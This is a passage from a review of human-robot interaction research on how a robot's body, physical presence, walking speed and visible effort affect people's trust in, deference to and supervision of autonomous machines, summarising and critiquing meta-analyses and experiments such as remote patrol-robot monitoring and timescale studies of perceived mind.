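# How a physical body and human-like limits change people's trust in autonomous machines

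## What trust, sympathy and deference towards a machine mean

An embodied agent is a machine that perceives and acts in the physical world through its own body, such as a cleaning robot or a self-driving car. Such machines usually work under oversight, meaning that a person monitors them and can correct or stop them. Since the 1990s, psychologists and researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) have studied how people respond to machines that speak, move or seem to make an effort. Their findings are relevant to whether a body, and the everyday limits that come with one, make people worse at overseeing a machine.

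Suppose a program cleans up a customer database in one second and a robot cleans a room in an hour. If each botches one job in twenty, and the mistakes are equally serious, a supervisor has equal reason to check both. But the supervisor sees only the program's output, whereas they can watch the robot work its way around the chair legs and get stuck under the table. They may come to feel that the robot is trying hard, and may hesitate to interrupt it. They may also learn something useful, since an hour of visible work gives more evidence about how a machine operates than a second of hidden computation. Either sympathy or this evidence could make the supervisor more lenient towards the robot, and an observer would have trouble telling which was responsible.

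### Trust, reliance and the rest

Trust is a person's expectation that the machine will do what they need when its failure could harm them. This is close to the definition HRI researchers cite most, from Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which describes trust as an attitude towards an agent that might help someone reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which means letting the machine act, or acting on its output, without checking. In their model, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes too long.

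Deference means following the machine's direction or judgement over one's own. People can defer to a machine even after losing trust in it. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically. This made participants think it less reliable and less trustworthy, but they still carried out most of its odd requests.

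Sympathy is concern for the machine as if it could be hurt, tired out or wronged. It is related to anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits or mental states to something that is not human, and to mind perception, which means judging how far something can think, intend and feel. *Interactions With Robots* (Broadbent, 2017) describes a study by Gray and colleagues which found that people judge minds on two dimensions, agency (planning, memory, self-control) and experience (pain, hunger, fear). People rated a robot as having moderate agency and very little experience. Sympathy presumably depends more on perceived experience, so people won't necessarily pity a robot just because they think it is capable.

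A person can show sympathy, deference, reliance or trust towards a machine without showing the others. For example, a woman whose robot vacuum cleaner is caught on the fringe of a rug may feel sorry for it and lift it free, then check under the sofa because it missed that spot last week. She sympathises with the robot but does not rely on it. If she follows the app's instruction to move the sofa, though she thinks it pointless, she is deferring. If she is late for work the next morning and leaves without checking, she is relying on the robot, even though her trust in it hasn't changed.

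Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and its actual reliability at each task. If a robot does well on hard floors and badly on carpet, a middling level of trust may match its average reliability but be too low for hard floors and too high for carpet. Trust that distinguishes between such tasks has what Lee and See call functional specificity. They also describe temporal specificity, which is trust that follows changes in the machine's ability from one moment to the next, for instance when dirt covers a sensor.

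Overtrust is trusting or relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish it from complacency, in which a person stops paying attention, because someone who overtrusts actively assumes that the machine can do more than it can. They also quote a definition from Wagner and colleagues, in which a person underestimates either the chance of a mistake or the loss that would follow. A supervisor who accurately estimates a robot's fault rate can therefore still misjudge the risk.

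An operator can judge a machine correctly and still step in too late. The intervention threshold is how likely a fault must seem before the operator steps in. An operator who dislikes interrupting a robot that seems to be working hard may wait for stronger signs of trouble, even if their trust is well calibrated. A questionnaire about trust would not detect this.

### Body, presence, looks and limits

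A robot in a room usually differs from a program in several ways. It has a body, and it is physically present, meaning in the same place as the person rather than on a screen or in virtual reality. It may also look human, and it may work under a shared constraint, meaning something that limits the machine roughly as it limits a person, such as walking pace, a speed limit or a task that takes visible time. Any of these four features can occur without some of the others.

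| Machine | Has a body | Physically present | Looks human | Shared constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database program | no | no | no | no |
| Cleaning robot in the same room | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The same robot on a camera feed | yes | no | no | yes |
| Animated human face on a screen | no | no | yes | no |
| Welding arm, faster than any person | yes | yes | no | hardly |
| Chatbot with an added typing delay | no | no | no | in appearance only |

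Most research concerns the first two columns. In *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) reviewed 65 studies of what they call the embodiment hypothesis, the idea that a physical body measurably changes how social interactions go and how people perceive them. They point out that most socially interactive robots could do their jobs without a body, because they mainly talk, gesture and encourage. The body's limits are almost incidental for these robots, but they matter more for a machine that cleans, carries or drives, because its body sets the pace of the work. Comparisons of physical and on-screen robots are therefore better evidence about presence than about shared constraints. When pooled in 2025, these comparisons showed no reliable difference on most measures.

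People can feel sympathy for a machine that doesn't look human. Broadbent describes an experiment by Hoenen and colleagues in which people watched a robot vacuum cleaner, which had no face or limbs. They felt more compassion when someone verbally harassed it than when nobody did. They were probably responding to the harassment, which treated the machine as something that could take offence.

Experiments can easily combine these properties. In *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy* (2007), Scheutz and Crowell argued that a body combined with autonomy would lead people to treat robots differently from computers, which lack a body, and from cars, which at the time lacked autonomy. In a series of experiments, they gave each of 35 people three minutes to guide a robot by spoken commands to a spot from which it could transmit data. After one minute, the robot announced that its battery was somewhat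 low and that they had to hurry. The researchers wanted to know whether a stressed-sounding voice would make people more willing to accept a robot with its own goals. A low battery is a limit that people share, or at least resembles fatigue, while a stressed voice is a human trait. Someone who hurried after the message could have been responding to the limit, the voice, or the plain information that time was short, and researchers would have to vary these separately to find out which.

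### Social habit or track record

The older of two competing general explanations for such results is that people apply social habits to machines automatically. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules and expectations, including gender stereotypes, to computers, and called the behaviour mindless. HRI researchers call this idea "computers are social actors" (CASA). Its proponents argued that because only living things behaved socially for almost all of human history, people evolved to respond socially to social cues before reflecting. The theory does not require people to believe that the computer has feelings. This distinguishes it from anthropomorphism as CASA theorists used the word, to mean a conscious belief.

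The best-known experiment behind the theory tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught participants a set of facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. They then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. In the original 1994 study, with ten people per group, ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if people were sparing the machine's feelings. Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), and ratings averaged 5.7 in both groups.

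Heyselaar concludes that the effect may hold only for technology that is still new to people. That is a serious problem for the original theory, which said that experience should make no difference. But Heyselaar acknowledges another possible explanation, which is that people who assume all computers share data may have been polite on both machines. Both averages are close to the polite figure from 1994, which fits this explanation, though comparing Stanford undergraduates of that time with a Dutch sample from 2022 is unreliable. If novelty is the explanation, robots may still be unfamiliar enough to trigger the response. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) makes the same assumption about chatbots.

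The rival explanation is that people trust machines according to performance. Its main quantitative support comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011). In the correlational studies it pooled, trust correlated at r = 0.34 with the robot's performance, such as its reliability and false alarm rate, but at only 0.03 with the robot's attributes, such as its personality, its nearness and how human it seemed. The gap was smaller in the experiments, where changing performance shifted trust by 0.71 standard deviations and changing attributes shifted it by 0.47. However, the experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies, compared with eight for attributes.

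The experiments don't fully support the popular summary that performance matters and appearance doesn't. The 2011 analysis combined nearness and human likeness in its "attributes" category, so their effects can't be separated. Nearly all the studies also measured trust by asking people once, after the interaction, which doesn't measure reliance. A 2021 update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, kept the broad division into human, robot and contextual factors and found significant influences in all three, whereas the 2011 analysis had found little evidence for the human factors.

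If trust depends on social habit, the supervisor will give the cleaning robot more benefit of the doubt than the database program at the same fault rate, and being told that rate will do little to change this. On Heyselaar's amended version, this leniency fades as cleaning robots become ordinary. If trust depends on performance, it will fall after each badly cleaned room, and the supervisor will eventually trust the two machines equally if their records are equal. The robot's body could still matter in the first few days, when the supervisor has little else to go on.

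Lee and See list three bases of trust: performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). A body that moves slowly in plain view shows people how the machine works. If they trust it more than a program, they may be responding sensibly to better information. An experiment that compares the two therefore has to equalise what people can learn about each, as well as how often each fails.

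The two accounts may also describe different kinds of trust. In *Trust*, Law and Scheutz (2019) surveyed 33 human-robot interaction experiments and distinguished performance-based trust from relation-based trust. The first is trust in a robot's competence at a task, and the second is trust in the robot as a sincere and ethical social partner. A nursing home might welcome a robot as a companion but never let it sort the residents' pills. Law and Scheutz found that studies often conflated the two, and that researchers who asked relation-based questions lacked objective ways to measure the answers. A high trust score in such a study may therefore show only that people like the robot's company, not that they trust its competence.

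### From feeling to worse supervision

The worry about oversight joins three claims into a chain:

1. A body or a shared constraint changes what a person feels towards the machine.
2. That feeling changes what the person does, so that they rely on the machine more or become less willing to step in.
3. The change in behaviour makes supervision worse.

Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them can fail while the others hold. *One size fits all?* (Nientimp, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the second link failed. In the study, 32 people lived with Cozmo, a small toy-like robot, for three days and played with it for at least 20 minutes a day. Before and after, they rated how human it seemed and did a task that measures everyday considerateness. The task offers, for example, two blue pens and one black one, and taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the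 next person a choice of colour. After three days, people saw Cozmo as more humanlike but were no more considerate towards it. This may be partly because a robot has little use for a pen. A second study used items of similar value to humans and robots. Considerate choices were more common than in earlier work, but describing the robot in more human terms still made no difference.

The second link has better support for trust than for sympathy. Hancock and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who trusted a robot less intervened sooner. They also mention a bomb disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it Purple Hearts, the US medal for wounded soldiers. The soldiers were honouring the robot for doing its job well, and the story is good evidence of their affection but no evidence that they operated it badly.

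The third link fails whenever the machine deserves more reliance than it gets. Lee and See describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits; a little more goodwill towards the machine might have helped. They also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. That lapse didn't require any sympathy for the navigation system. A lapse in oversight of a robot therefore shows that the robot's body caused the lapse only if people watch a comparable machine without a body more closely.

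### Who does the overseeing

The people who oversee embodied agents are in quite different positions. An on-site supervisor is responsible for one or more machines in the same building and can walk over and stop them. A safety driver sits inside a self-driving car and has perhaps a second or two to steer or brake. The driver could also be hurt in a crash, which may affect how readily they intervene. Law and Scheutz describe a driving simulator study in which people who expected a small electric shock after a crash took over from the car more often, although the car drove no worse. A co-worker has another job to do and may have no formal duty to watch the robot, but could be nearest the stop button. A householder has probably had no training and lives with the machine for years.

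Remote operators are a useful test of whether physical presence or shared constraints soften people's judgement of a machine, because they watch through cameras, sometimes several machines at a time, and are never in the same place as any of them. If physical presence is responsible, moving supervision to a control room should remove the effect. If shared constraints are responsible, an operator who watches a robot inch down a corridor on a screen would still be slow to stop it.

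## Experiments that compare a robot in the room with the same agent on a screen

Researchers test whether physical presence matters by keeping the robot, its script and the task the same and changing only where the robot is. Half the participants might sit across a table from the robot, while the other half watch it over live video from the next room. Some experiments add an animated character that looks like the robot and speaks the same lines. The character and the robot on video both appear on a screen, so comparing them tests whether having a real body matters even when that body is in another room.

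These experiments can't test how human-like limits affect trust, because the robot is equally slow in both conditions. Putting the robot on a screen removes its physical presence, but also makes it look smaller, flattens its gestures and removes any chance of a collision. Any of these changes could affect how people respond.

### The early case for presence

In one experiment, published in 2011, people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both conditions. To test trust, the robot made an unusual request, asking them to put books in a rubbish bin. People were more likely to comply when the robot was in the room, and they also gave it more personal space.

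The robot in the room still got more compliance and more space than the robot on video when the video included three-dimensional information that made its gestures clearer. The researchers added this condition because people watching flat video might have found the robot's pointing hard to follow and ignored the request because they misunderstood it.

The result is better evidence of deference than of trust, because people may find it awkward to refuse a robot standing next to them, or may assume that the experimenter wants the book thrown away.

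Kidd and Breazeal's *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (2004) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about presence. In their first experiment, 32 people each interacted with a person, a robot and an animated copy of the robot. A screen hid everything but the eyes, and a voice asked participants to pick up coloured blocks and put them back. People found the robot more enjoyable, credible and informative than the animation, but no more reliable or fair. The statistics probably overstate the precision of these results. Some tests have over 2,000 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations an analysis assumes), which suggests Kidd and Breazeal treated answers from the same person as independent.

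In the second experiment, 82 people interacted with a new robot that had a face and could lean towards them. Half sat across a table from it. The rest saw it on a television, turned on its side and put in the same place, which showed the robot live from an adjacent room. Some participants worked on a desert survival problem with the robot, and others listened to it read a lesson and then answered its questions. Kidd and Breazeal found no significant difference between the robot and television groups on any of eight scales, including trustworthiness and reliability. They concluded that people respond to a robot because it is real, whether or not it is in the room. But they never compared the televised robot directly with an animation, and inferred the difference from two experiments with different robots and tasks.

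*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments and found that robots were more persuasive, and people viewed them more positively, when they were in the room than when people saw the same robot on video or an animated counterpart. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. When the robot and the animated character both appeared on a screen, people responded to them similarly. Li concluded that people were responding to the robot's presence and that having a body made little difference on its own.

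Deng and colleagues' 2019 review also favoured physical robots. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, report that it found a body improves people's perceptions of an agent and can improve task performance, particularly when the robot has a superior or subordinate role. The finding is relevant to oversight because a supervised machine is a subordinate, but better performance on a joint task doesn't mean better supervision.

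Li assessed the direction of each effect. This method can show the direction of most effects but not their size, and a small experiment can count as much as a large one. It also can't correct for experiments that found no effect and were never published.

### What the pooled results show

*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 34 studies that compared a robot in the room with the same type of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. A meta-analysis converts the studies' results to a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to larger samples. This one covered anthropomorphism, engagement and social presence, which is the sense of dealing with a real social being. It expressed the results as correlations, where zero means that the robot's location made no difference. The averages below exclude some outlying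 results.

| Outcome | Studies | People | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Variation beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | 75% |

All three intervals include zero, so none of the averages is statistically significant. These outcomes also don't include trust. A 2025 preprint, *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, covers trust as one of eight aspects of acceptance, which also include attitude, anxiety and actual use. It draws on 30 studies with 1,944 people. The average effect on acceptance was 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16, and the effect on trust was not significant. The preprint uses the same general method as Esterwood and colleagues' analysis and probably includes many of the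 same experiments, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

Esterwood and colleagues conclude that virtual robots are viable substitutes in research. Their results don't establish this, because failing to find a difference doesn't show equivalence. Their interval for engagement extends to −0.41, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, and most psychologists would call that large. The preprint's interval is much narrower, and its upper end corresponds to about a third of a standard deviation. Physical presence therefore probably has at most a modest average effect on acceptance, while its average effect on engagement could be anything from negligible to large.

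### Why an average of zero can hide real effects

The last column of the table gives I², a common measure of heterogeneity, which is how much experiments disagree with each other. I² estimates the share of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance would produce. For social presence, it is 79%. The correlations from individual experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.35, nearly three times the average correlation. Presence may therefore have mattered a good deal in some experiments, and in different directions.

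Suppose having a delivery robot beside them makes office staff more willing to help it, but also warier of it when it carries hot coffee. Averaging the two effects on cooperation could give a figure near zero, even though the robot's presence makes a difference in both situations.

Experiments on personal space have produced conflicting results. In the book-moving experiment, people kept further away from the robot in the room than from the one on video. But *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Li, van Almkerk and colleagues in which people allowed a robot closer in reality than in virtual reality. Perhaps a robot on a flat screen poses no threat, whereas one in a headset seems to loom. If so, the effect of a robot's physical presence depends on whether researchers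 compare it with a flat screen or a headset.

Esterwood and colleagues checked whether the type of display explained the disagreement. For social presence, the average was −0.25 for comparisons with a screen and almost zero for comparisons with virtual reality. Neither average was statistically significant, and the virtual reality average came from only four experiments. The preprint on acceptance also tested the field of application, the person's role and the type of measurement, but none explained the variation.

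Some of the disagreement between experiments may arise because their questionnaires measured different things under the same name. *Are robots social beings* (2025) points out that researchers don't measure social presence consistently. In Esterwood and colleagues' sample, each study of social presence used a different measure, and so did each study of engagement.

Esterwood and colleagues removed three of the 12 social presence studies because their results were so far from the rest. They report that including them made no significant difference to the overall result, but these extreme results could be the most useful ones for working out where presence matters.

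Another possibility is that presence changes what people do more than what they say. Esterwood and colleagues report that a 2023 meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, *Embodiment matters in social HRI research*, found that physical robots produced stronger effects on objective measures, such as behaviour, but not on subjective ones, such as ratings. Esterwood and colleagues looked for the same pattern in engagement and didn't find it. Experiments with objective measures averaged −0.17 and those with subjective measures averaged −0.08, and neither figure was significant.

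This is weak evidence against Roesler and colleagues' findings. The objective figure comes from five experiments, and its interval of −0.61 to 0.26 is compatible with a large effect. Roesler and colleagues also studied a different question, how well human-like design works, whereas Esterwood and colleagues pooled direct comparisons of robots in the room with virtual versions.

### Guarding servers with patrol robots

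Most of these comparisons involve a short conversation or game with one robot. Dallas and colleagues studied a task closer to supervision, in which people relied on two robots they often couldn't see directly. Each participant guarded two server rooms in different university buildings, with a robot patrolling each room. The robots followed fixed routes, sent video to a monitoring room and alerted the participant's phone when they detected a "hacker".

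A hacker needed 30 seconds at a keyboard to compromise a server, and participants could interrupt the hacker by coming within a metre. The servers were also heating up. Participants could vent a server from the monitoring room while it was at 80°C or below, but had to go to it once it got hotter. They therefore had to decide when to rely on the robots' alerts and when to check in person.

Fourteen people did the task in the real buildings and 14 did it in a simulation on a screen. The simulation reproduced the floor plans and the robots' speed and routes. The researchers measured how fast each person walked and set their avatar to walk at that speed. Everyone completed three 15-minute trials and filled in a trust questionnaire before the first trial and after each one.

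Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.66). The groups also protected the servers about equally well, had similar awareness of what was going on, and reported a similar sense of being present in the environment. People in the simulation found the task more mentally demanding, while those in the buildings, who had to walk between them, found it more physically demanding. Overall workload in the last trial was higher in the buildings, but only just significantly (p = 0.046), and an analysis of all three trials found no overall difference between the groups.

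The interviews suggest a difference that did not appear in the questionnaire. One person in the real buildings called the robots "pagers", and another compared them to security cameras. In the simulation, one person described the robot as an assistant, and another complained that a robot that had missed an intruder was a bad "teammate". These participants made the physical robots sound more like equipment than the simulated ones, which is the opposite of what the embodiment hypothesis predicts.

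However, single remarks are limited evidence, and the researchers' broader finding that the groups saw the robots differently also has a weakness.

The two researchers who coded the transcripts knew which group each person was in, and they coded all the real-building transcripts first. Their expectations could have influenced which themes they noticed.

People also gave different reasons for trusting the robots. One participant in the buildings trusted them most of the time because "they're in the room, physically", though others there preferred to check for intruders themselves. One participant in the simulation trusted them because they had missed no intruders and raised no false alarms. These reasons resemble the social and performance accounts of trust, respectively, but people who gave either one could get the same score on a questionnaire.

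With 14 people per group, a comparison of final trust scores would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. It would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four. The study therefore can't show that trust was the same in both settings. People described and did the job differently without a detectable change in trust or performance, and larger studies could test whether that pattern holds.

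The groups also used different strategies. People in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the video feeds, while those in the simulation patrolled more often. People with real robots therefore spent much of the time watching them on a screen from another room. The study compares a real job with a simulated one more than a robot in the room with a robot on a screen.

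The effort of walking may explain the difference in strategy. Patrolling real buildings is tiring, which gives people a reason to stay put and let the robots watch, whereas patrolling a simulation takes no physical effort. But several people in the simulation complained that their avatar was too slow, and one called its speed "atrocious", even though it matched their own walking pace. A pace that feels normal in person can evidently feel slow on a screen, so remote operators may have less patience with a robot moving at walking pace than people who walk beside it.

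### The same language model with and without a body

Language models give researchers a new way to keep an agent's abilities constant while changing its body. *Botson* (2026) compares a robot running OpenAI's GPT-4o with a voice-only agent using the same model. Participants rated the voice-only agent more helpful, at 4.33 on average against 2.83 for the robot. When asked which they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, their ratings averaged 3.00, the neutral point on a five-point scale.

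The robot's voice is a likely reason for the gap in helpfulness. Participants said the conversation with the voice-only agent flowed better and its voice sounded more natural, so the comparison changed the voice as well as the body. But people seem to have separated how pleasant the agent was to use from how much they trusted its answers, as a supervisor should.

*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared voice-only agents with agents shown as a virtual human on a screen. Average trust was 7.5 out of 10 for voice alone and 7.05 with the virtual human, and average effectiveness was 8.15 and 7.2, respectively. The trust gap is small compared with the spread of the ratings, so it is weak evidence that a visible body reduces trust.

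Neither experiment compared a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen, so they can't isolate the effect of physical presence. They are evidence against the idea that a body or a face reliably makes people trust a model more, and an awkward body may even put people off.

### Whether ratings and behaviour diverge

Andriella and colleagues describe an experiment by Kontogiorgos and colleagues in which people's trust ratings didn't differ significantly between a robot and a smart speaker, but people were more willing to keep using the robot after failures. This looks like leniency towards a machine with a body. However, a robot and a speaker differ in more than presence, and being willing to use a machine again isn't the same as failing to stop it during a mistake.

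In other experiments, ratings and behaviour showed the same pattern. In the book-moving experiment, people complied more with the robot in the room and rated the interaction more positively. Andriella and colleagues cite healthcare research in which people followed a robot's instructions more than a tablet's and trusted the robot more. Dallas and colleagues cite an experiment by Plomin and colleagues that found no significant difference between virtual and real settings in reported trust or trusting behaviour.

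Differences in exposure time may explain some of the conflicting results. Dallas and colleagues describe work by Wijnen and colleagues in which some people at first behaved less trustingly towards a virtual robot than towards a real one, but the difference disappeared with exposure. Andriella and colleagues describe a longer study by van Maris and colleagues in which trust in a robot tended to rise over repeated sessions but didn't differ significantly from trust in a virtual version. A single short session could therefore overstate the effect of presence or miss a gradual change in trust.

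Roesler and colleagues' meta-analysis is the best support for a general divergence, but in the preprint on acceptance, the type of measure didn't explain why results differed between experiments. A divergence is plausible in particular situations, especially after a failure, but the evidence doesn't establish a general rule. The behaviours in these experiments, such as throwing away a book or keeping a distance, also differ from supervising a robot. A more direct test would have one group share a room with a faulty robot and another watch the same robot on camera, and measure how long each group waits before pressing stop.

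## Experiments on human speed and visible effort

A smaller group of experiments varies human-like limits directly, by changing either how fast something moves or how hard a partner seems to be working. Most of them measured whether people thought something had a mind, how favorably they judged someone, or how long they continued a shared task, rather than trust, so they provide indirect evidence about supervision.

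### Speed and the appearance of a mind

Plants turn towards the light so slowly that few people would say they want to, but in a time-lapse film they can look as if they do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that people most readily see a mind in things that move at roughly human speed. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) tested this in four studies in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*.

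In the first study, 240 people each rated ten or eleven targets, such as wolves, sloths, vines and rocks, on how fast they move and how much they seem to have a mind. People saw more mind in targets whose speed was closer to human speed. The correlation between perceived mind and distance from human speed averaged between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three samples. Part of this is probably due to rocks and plants, which hardly move and which few people think have minds. Among animals alone, a curve explained 37% of the differences in perceived mind, while a straight line explained only 6%. Brain weight explained little. However, people already have opinions about wolves and sloths, which may have influenced both ratings.

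Of the four studies, only the second included robots. Sixty-three students watched nine films. Four showed robots doing things like jumping or hammering in a nail, one showed a rectangle following a circle, and four were stop-motion films of toys. Each student saw three films in slow motion, three at about the rhythm of an adult walking, and three at 2.5 to 8 times that rhythm. They then rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each character seemed. Ratings were highest at human pace and lower at slower and faster speeds, forming an inverted U.

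This evidence about robots is weaker than it looks. The fast films lasted three seconds on average and the slow ones 88, so students had very little time to see a mind in the fast characters. The results also showed a straight-line trend, slightly stronger than the curve, in which the fastest characters scored lowest. The clearest finding is therefore that speeded-up machines seemed mindless. The analysis pooled the robots with the toys and shapes, so it doesn't show how strong the pattern was for robots alone.

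In the third study, 49 students watched films of three people walking along a city street and rated how competent, intelligent and smart each seemed, and how far each appeared to have a mind. The first walker each student saw moved at 0.67, 1.35 or 2.03 metres per second, and the middle speed matched the average pace in a city of similar size. The students gave the highest ratings to people walking at normal speed. This was true even of ratings for the first walker alone, so it didn't depend on comparing walkers. Across all three films, the slowest walkers scored lowest, whereas in the second study the fastest characters did. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that their choice of speeds may have produced both results.

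In the last study, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob oozing down a street and eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob's speed was constant, but the people in the background moved at a third of its speed, the same speed, or 3.3 times its speed. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when the people moved at the same speed as it did. The blob's animation was identical in every version, so neither its duration nor its smoothness can explain the result. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and only borderline significant (p about 0.05).

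If the blob result is right, how much of a mind people see in a machine depends on its speed relative to the people around it. A delivery robot might seem to have more of a mind in a corridor full of walkers than in an empty warehouse. A supervisor who reviews a day's footage at eight times normal speed might see less of a mind in the robot than a co-worker who walked beside it. Both examples are guesses, because nobody in these studies supervised anything.

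Morewedge and colleagues propose two main reasons for the inverted U. The first is that people gain most from reading the intentions of things that move at their own speed, which they can chase, escape or imitate. They gain little from working out what a much faster or slower thing wants, because they can't outrun the faster one and can easily avoid the slower one. The second reason is self-centredness. People know their own minds best, so they attribute richer minds to whatever resembles them.

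The ratings mostly concerned thought and intention, not the capacity to suffer, so the four studies reveal little about sympathy.

### More mind, or a better impression?

Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) tested another explanation of the results in *Timescale Halo*. They pointed out that the original ratings of mind used flattering words such as "intelligent", so a person walking at normal speed might score well just because they make a good impression (a halo effect).

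To separate the two explanations, they showed 96 students the earlier films of pedestrians and asked them to rate the walkers on 16 mental traits, half of them good, such as creative and loyal, and half bad, such as scheming and jealous. Scheming requires a mind, so if a normal pace makes people see more mind, normal walkers should seem more scheming as well as more creative. Instead, the students rated normal walkers highest on good traits and lowest on bad ones. On a seven-point scale, good traits averaged 4.59 for normal walkers, 4.24 for slow ones and 4.12 for fast ones. Bad traits averaged 3.92 for normal walkers, 4.21 for slow ones and 4.46 for fast ones.

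The students' general feeling about each walker accounted statistically for 63% of the link between unusual speeds and bad traits, but only 22% of the link with good traits. A halo effect therefore probably explains only part of the pattern.

A halo effect would matter more for trust than a perceived mind would, because it changes how people judge qualities they want in a worker, such as helpfulness. People walking at a normal speed averaged 4.76 for helpfulness, about a point more than slow or fast walkers. Slow walkers seemed the most patient, but also the loneliest and most nervous, so slowness might attract sympathy while making a worse impression overall. But Hernandez and colleagues studied only human walkers, and people may judge slow robots differently.

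A third test found no effect of speed. In an undergraduate thesis, *Attributing Mind to Others*, Zhuzha (2011) pointed out that the original slow and fast walkers moved at speeds people rarely see, about 2 and more than 7 kilometres per hour. Zhuzha filmed new walkers and set their speeds to 3.9, 4.7 and 5.7 kilometres per hour, all within the normal range. The 64 students in the analysis noticed the differences in speed, but their average ratings of mind were almost identical, at 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7.

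The sample was probably large enough to detect an effect as big as the original, but not a much smaller one. The films showed no other pedestrians, though the blob study suggests that people judge pace against whoever else is in view. Zhuzha also chose the speeds from a pilot test in which people walked unusually slowly, perhaps because they were unsure of the way. The students in the main study averaged 5.4 kilometres per hour, so the "fast" film was closest to their own pace.

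Zhuzha secretly timed participants on an errand to test the self-centred explanation, that people project their own minds onto those who resemble them. If so, participants should have seen the most mind in walkers who matched their own speed, but they didn't. Experiments by Waytz and colleagues, which Zhuzha describes, give better support to the usefulness explanation, that people see minds where doing so helps them predict behaviour. People saw more mind in robotic gadgets described as unpredictable, and in a robot when they could earn money by predicting its next moves. Supervisors also have to predict what a machine will do next, so their job may encourage them to see a mind in it, whatever its speed.

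More recent work has varied the speed of real robots. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) reports an experiment in which 32 people walked down a hallway towards a robot moving at either 1.4 metres per second, about normal walking pace, or twice that speed. They believed the robot was autonomous, but a hidden operator was driving it. Comfort ratings varied more at the higher speed, with standard deviations of 29–36% compared with 17–28%. However, comfort near an oncoming robot depends heavily on the risk of a collision, and someone could feel comfortable near a slow robot without trusting it to do its job.

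Pace may also matter when people and robots do manual work together. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) treats a difference in speed between a worker's hand and the robot's arm as a possible sign of low trust, because earlier studies linked synchronised movement to trust. That link is a correlation, so synchronised movement could be either a cause or a result of trust.

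### Why a partner's effort might matter

Effort, like speed, is a limit that people share with a slow robot. Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich proposed a theory of the sense of commitment, which is a motivation to carry on with a shared activity despite boredom or temptation. In their theory, this motivation grows with signs, such as visible effort, that a partner values the activity and may be relying on the other person. *Investing in Commitment* (Székely and Michael, 2018) gives the example of a tired guest who would like to leave a party after half an hour but may stay for a few hours because a colleague has clearly spent all day preparing it.

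Powell and Michael (2019) explain in *Feeling committed to a robot* that this kind of commitment, unlike a promise, comes in degrees, can arise without anyone intending it, and doesn't require a belief that an obligation exists. Someone could therefore feel committed to a robot while knowing that they owe it nothing.

Commitment also differs from trust, which doesn't directly explain why a person keeps doing their own part. A supervisor may wander off because they trust the robot completely, but may stay if they feel committed to the shared job.

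### The dull game

Székely and Michael tested the theory with a two-player version of Snake, a computer game in which players steer a snake towards apples. The participant moved the snake left and right, and a partner moved it up and down. Before each round, the partner supposedly had to solve a captcha (a puzzle that involves reading distorted characters) to unlock the game. Easy captchas had three characters and took four seconds, while hard ones had 12 and took 16 seconds.

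Each round then became duller. Apples appeared immediately for the first ten seconds, after which the delay before each new apple doubled every ten seconds. Nobody earned anything for collecting them. The participant could end the round at any time by pressing a button, and the researchers used the time until the button press as a measure of commitment.

An algorithm played the partner in every experiment. In the first, participants met a person in the waiting area and believed that this person was their partner. In the second, they knew that the partner was an algorithm. In the third, they solved the captchas themselves, which tested whether people simply want to avoid wasting earlier effort, no matter whose it was.

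In *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment* (2019), Székely, Powell and colleagues then told participants in Britain that they would play over the internet with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot in Italy. The robot took no part in the games. Participants watched videos of it practising the game and pressing keys to solve captchas, with keystroke sounds that the researchers had added afterwards. This time, the easy captchas took four to eight seconds and the hard ones 16 to 20.

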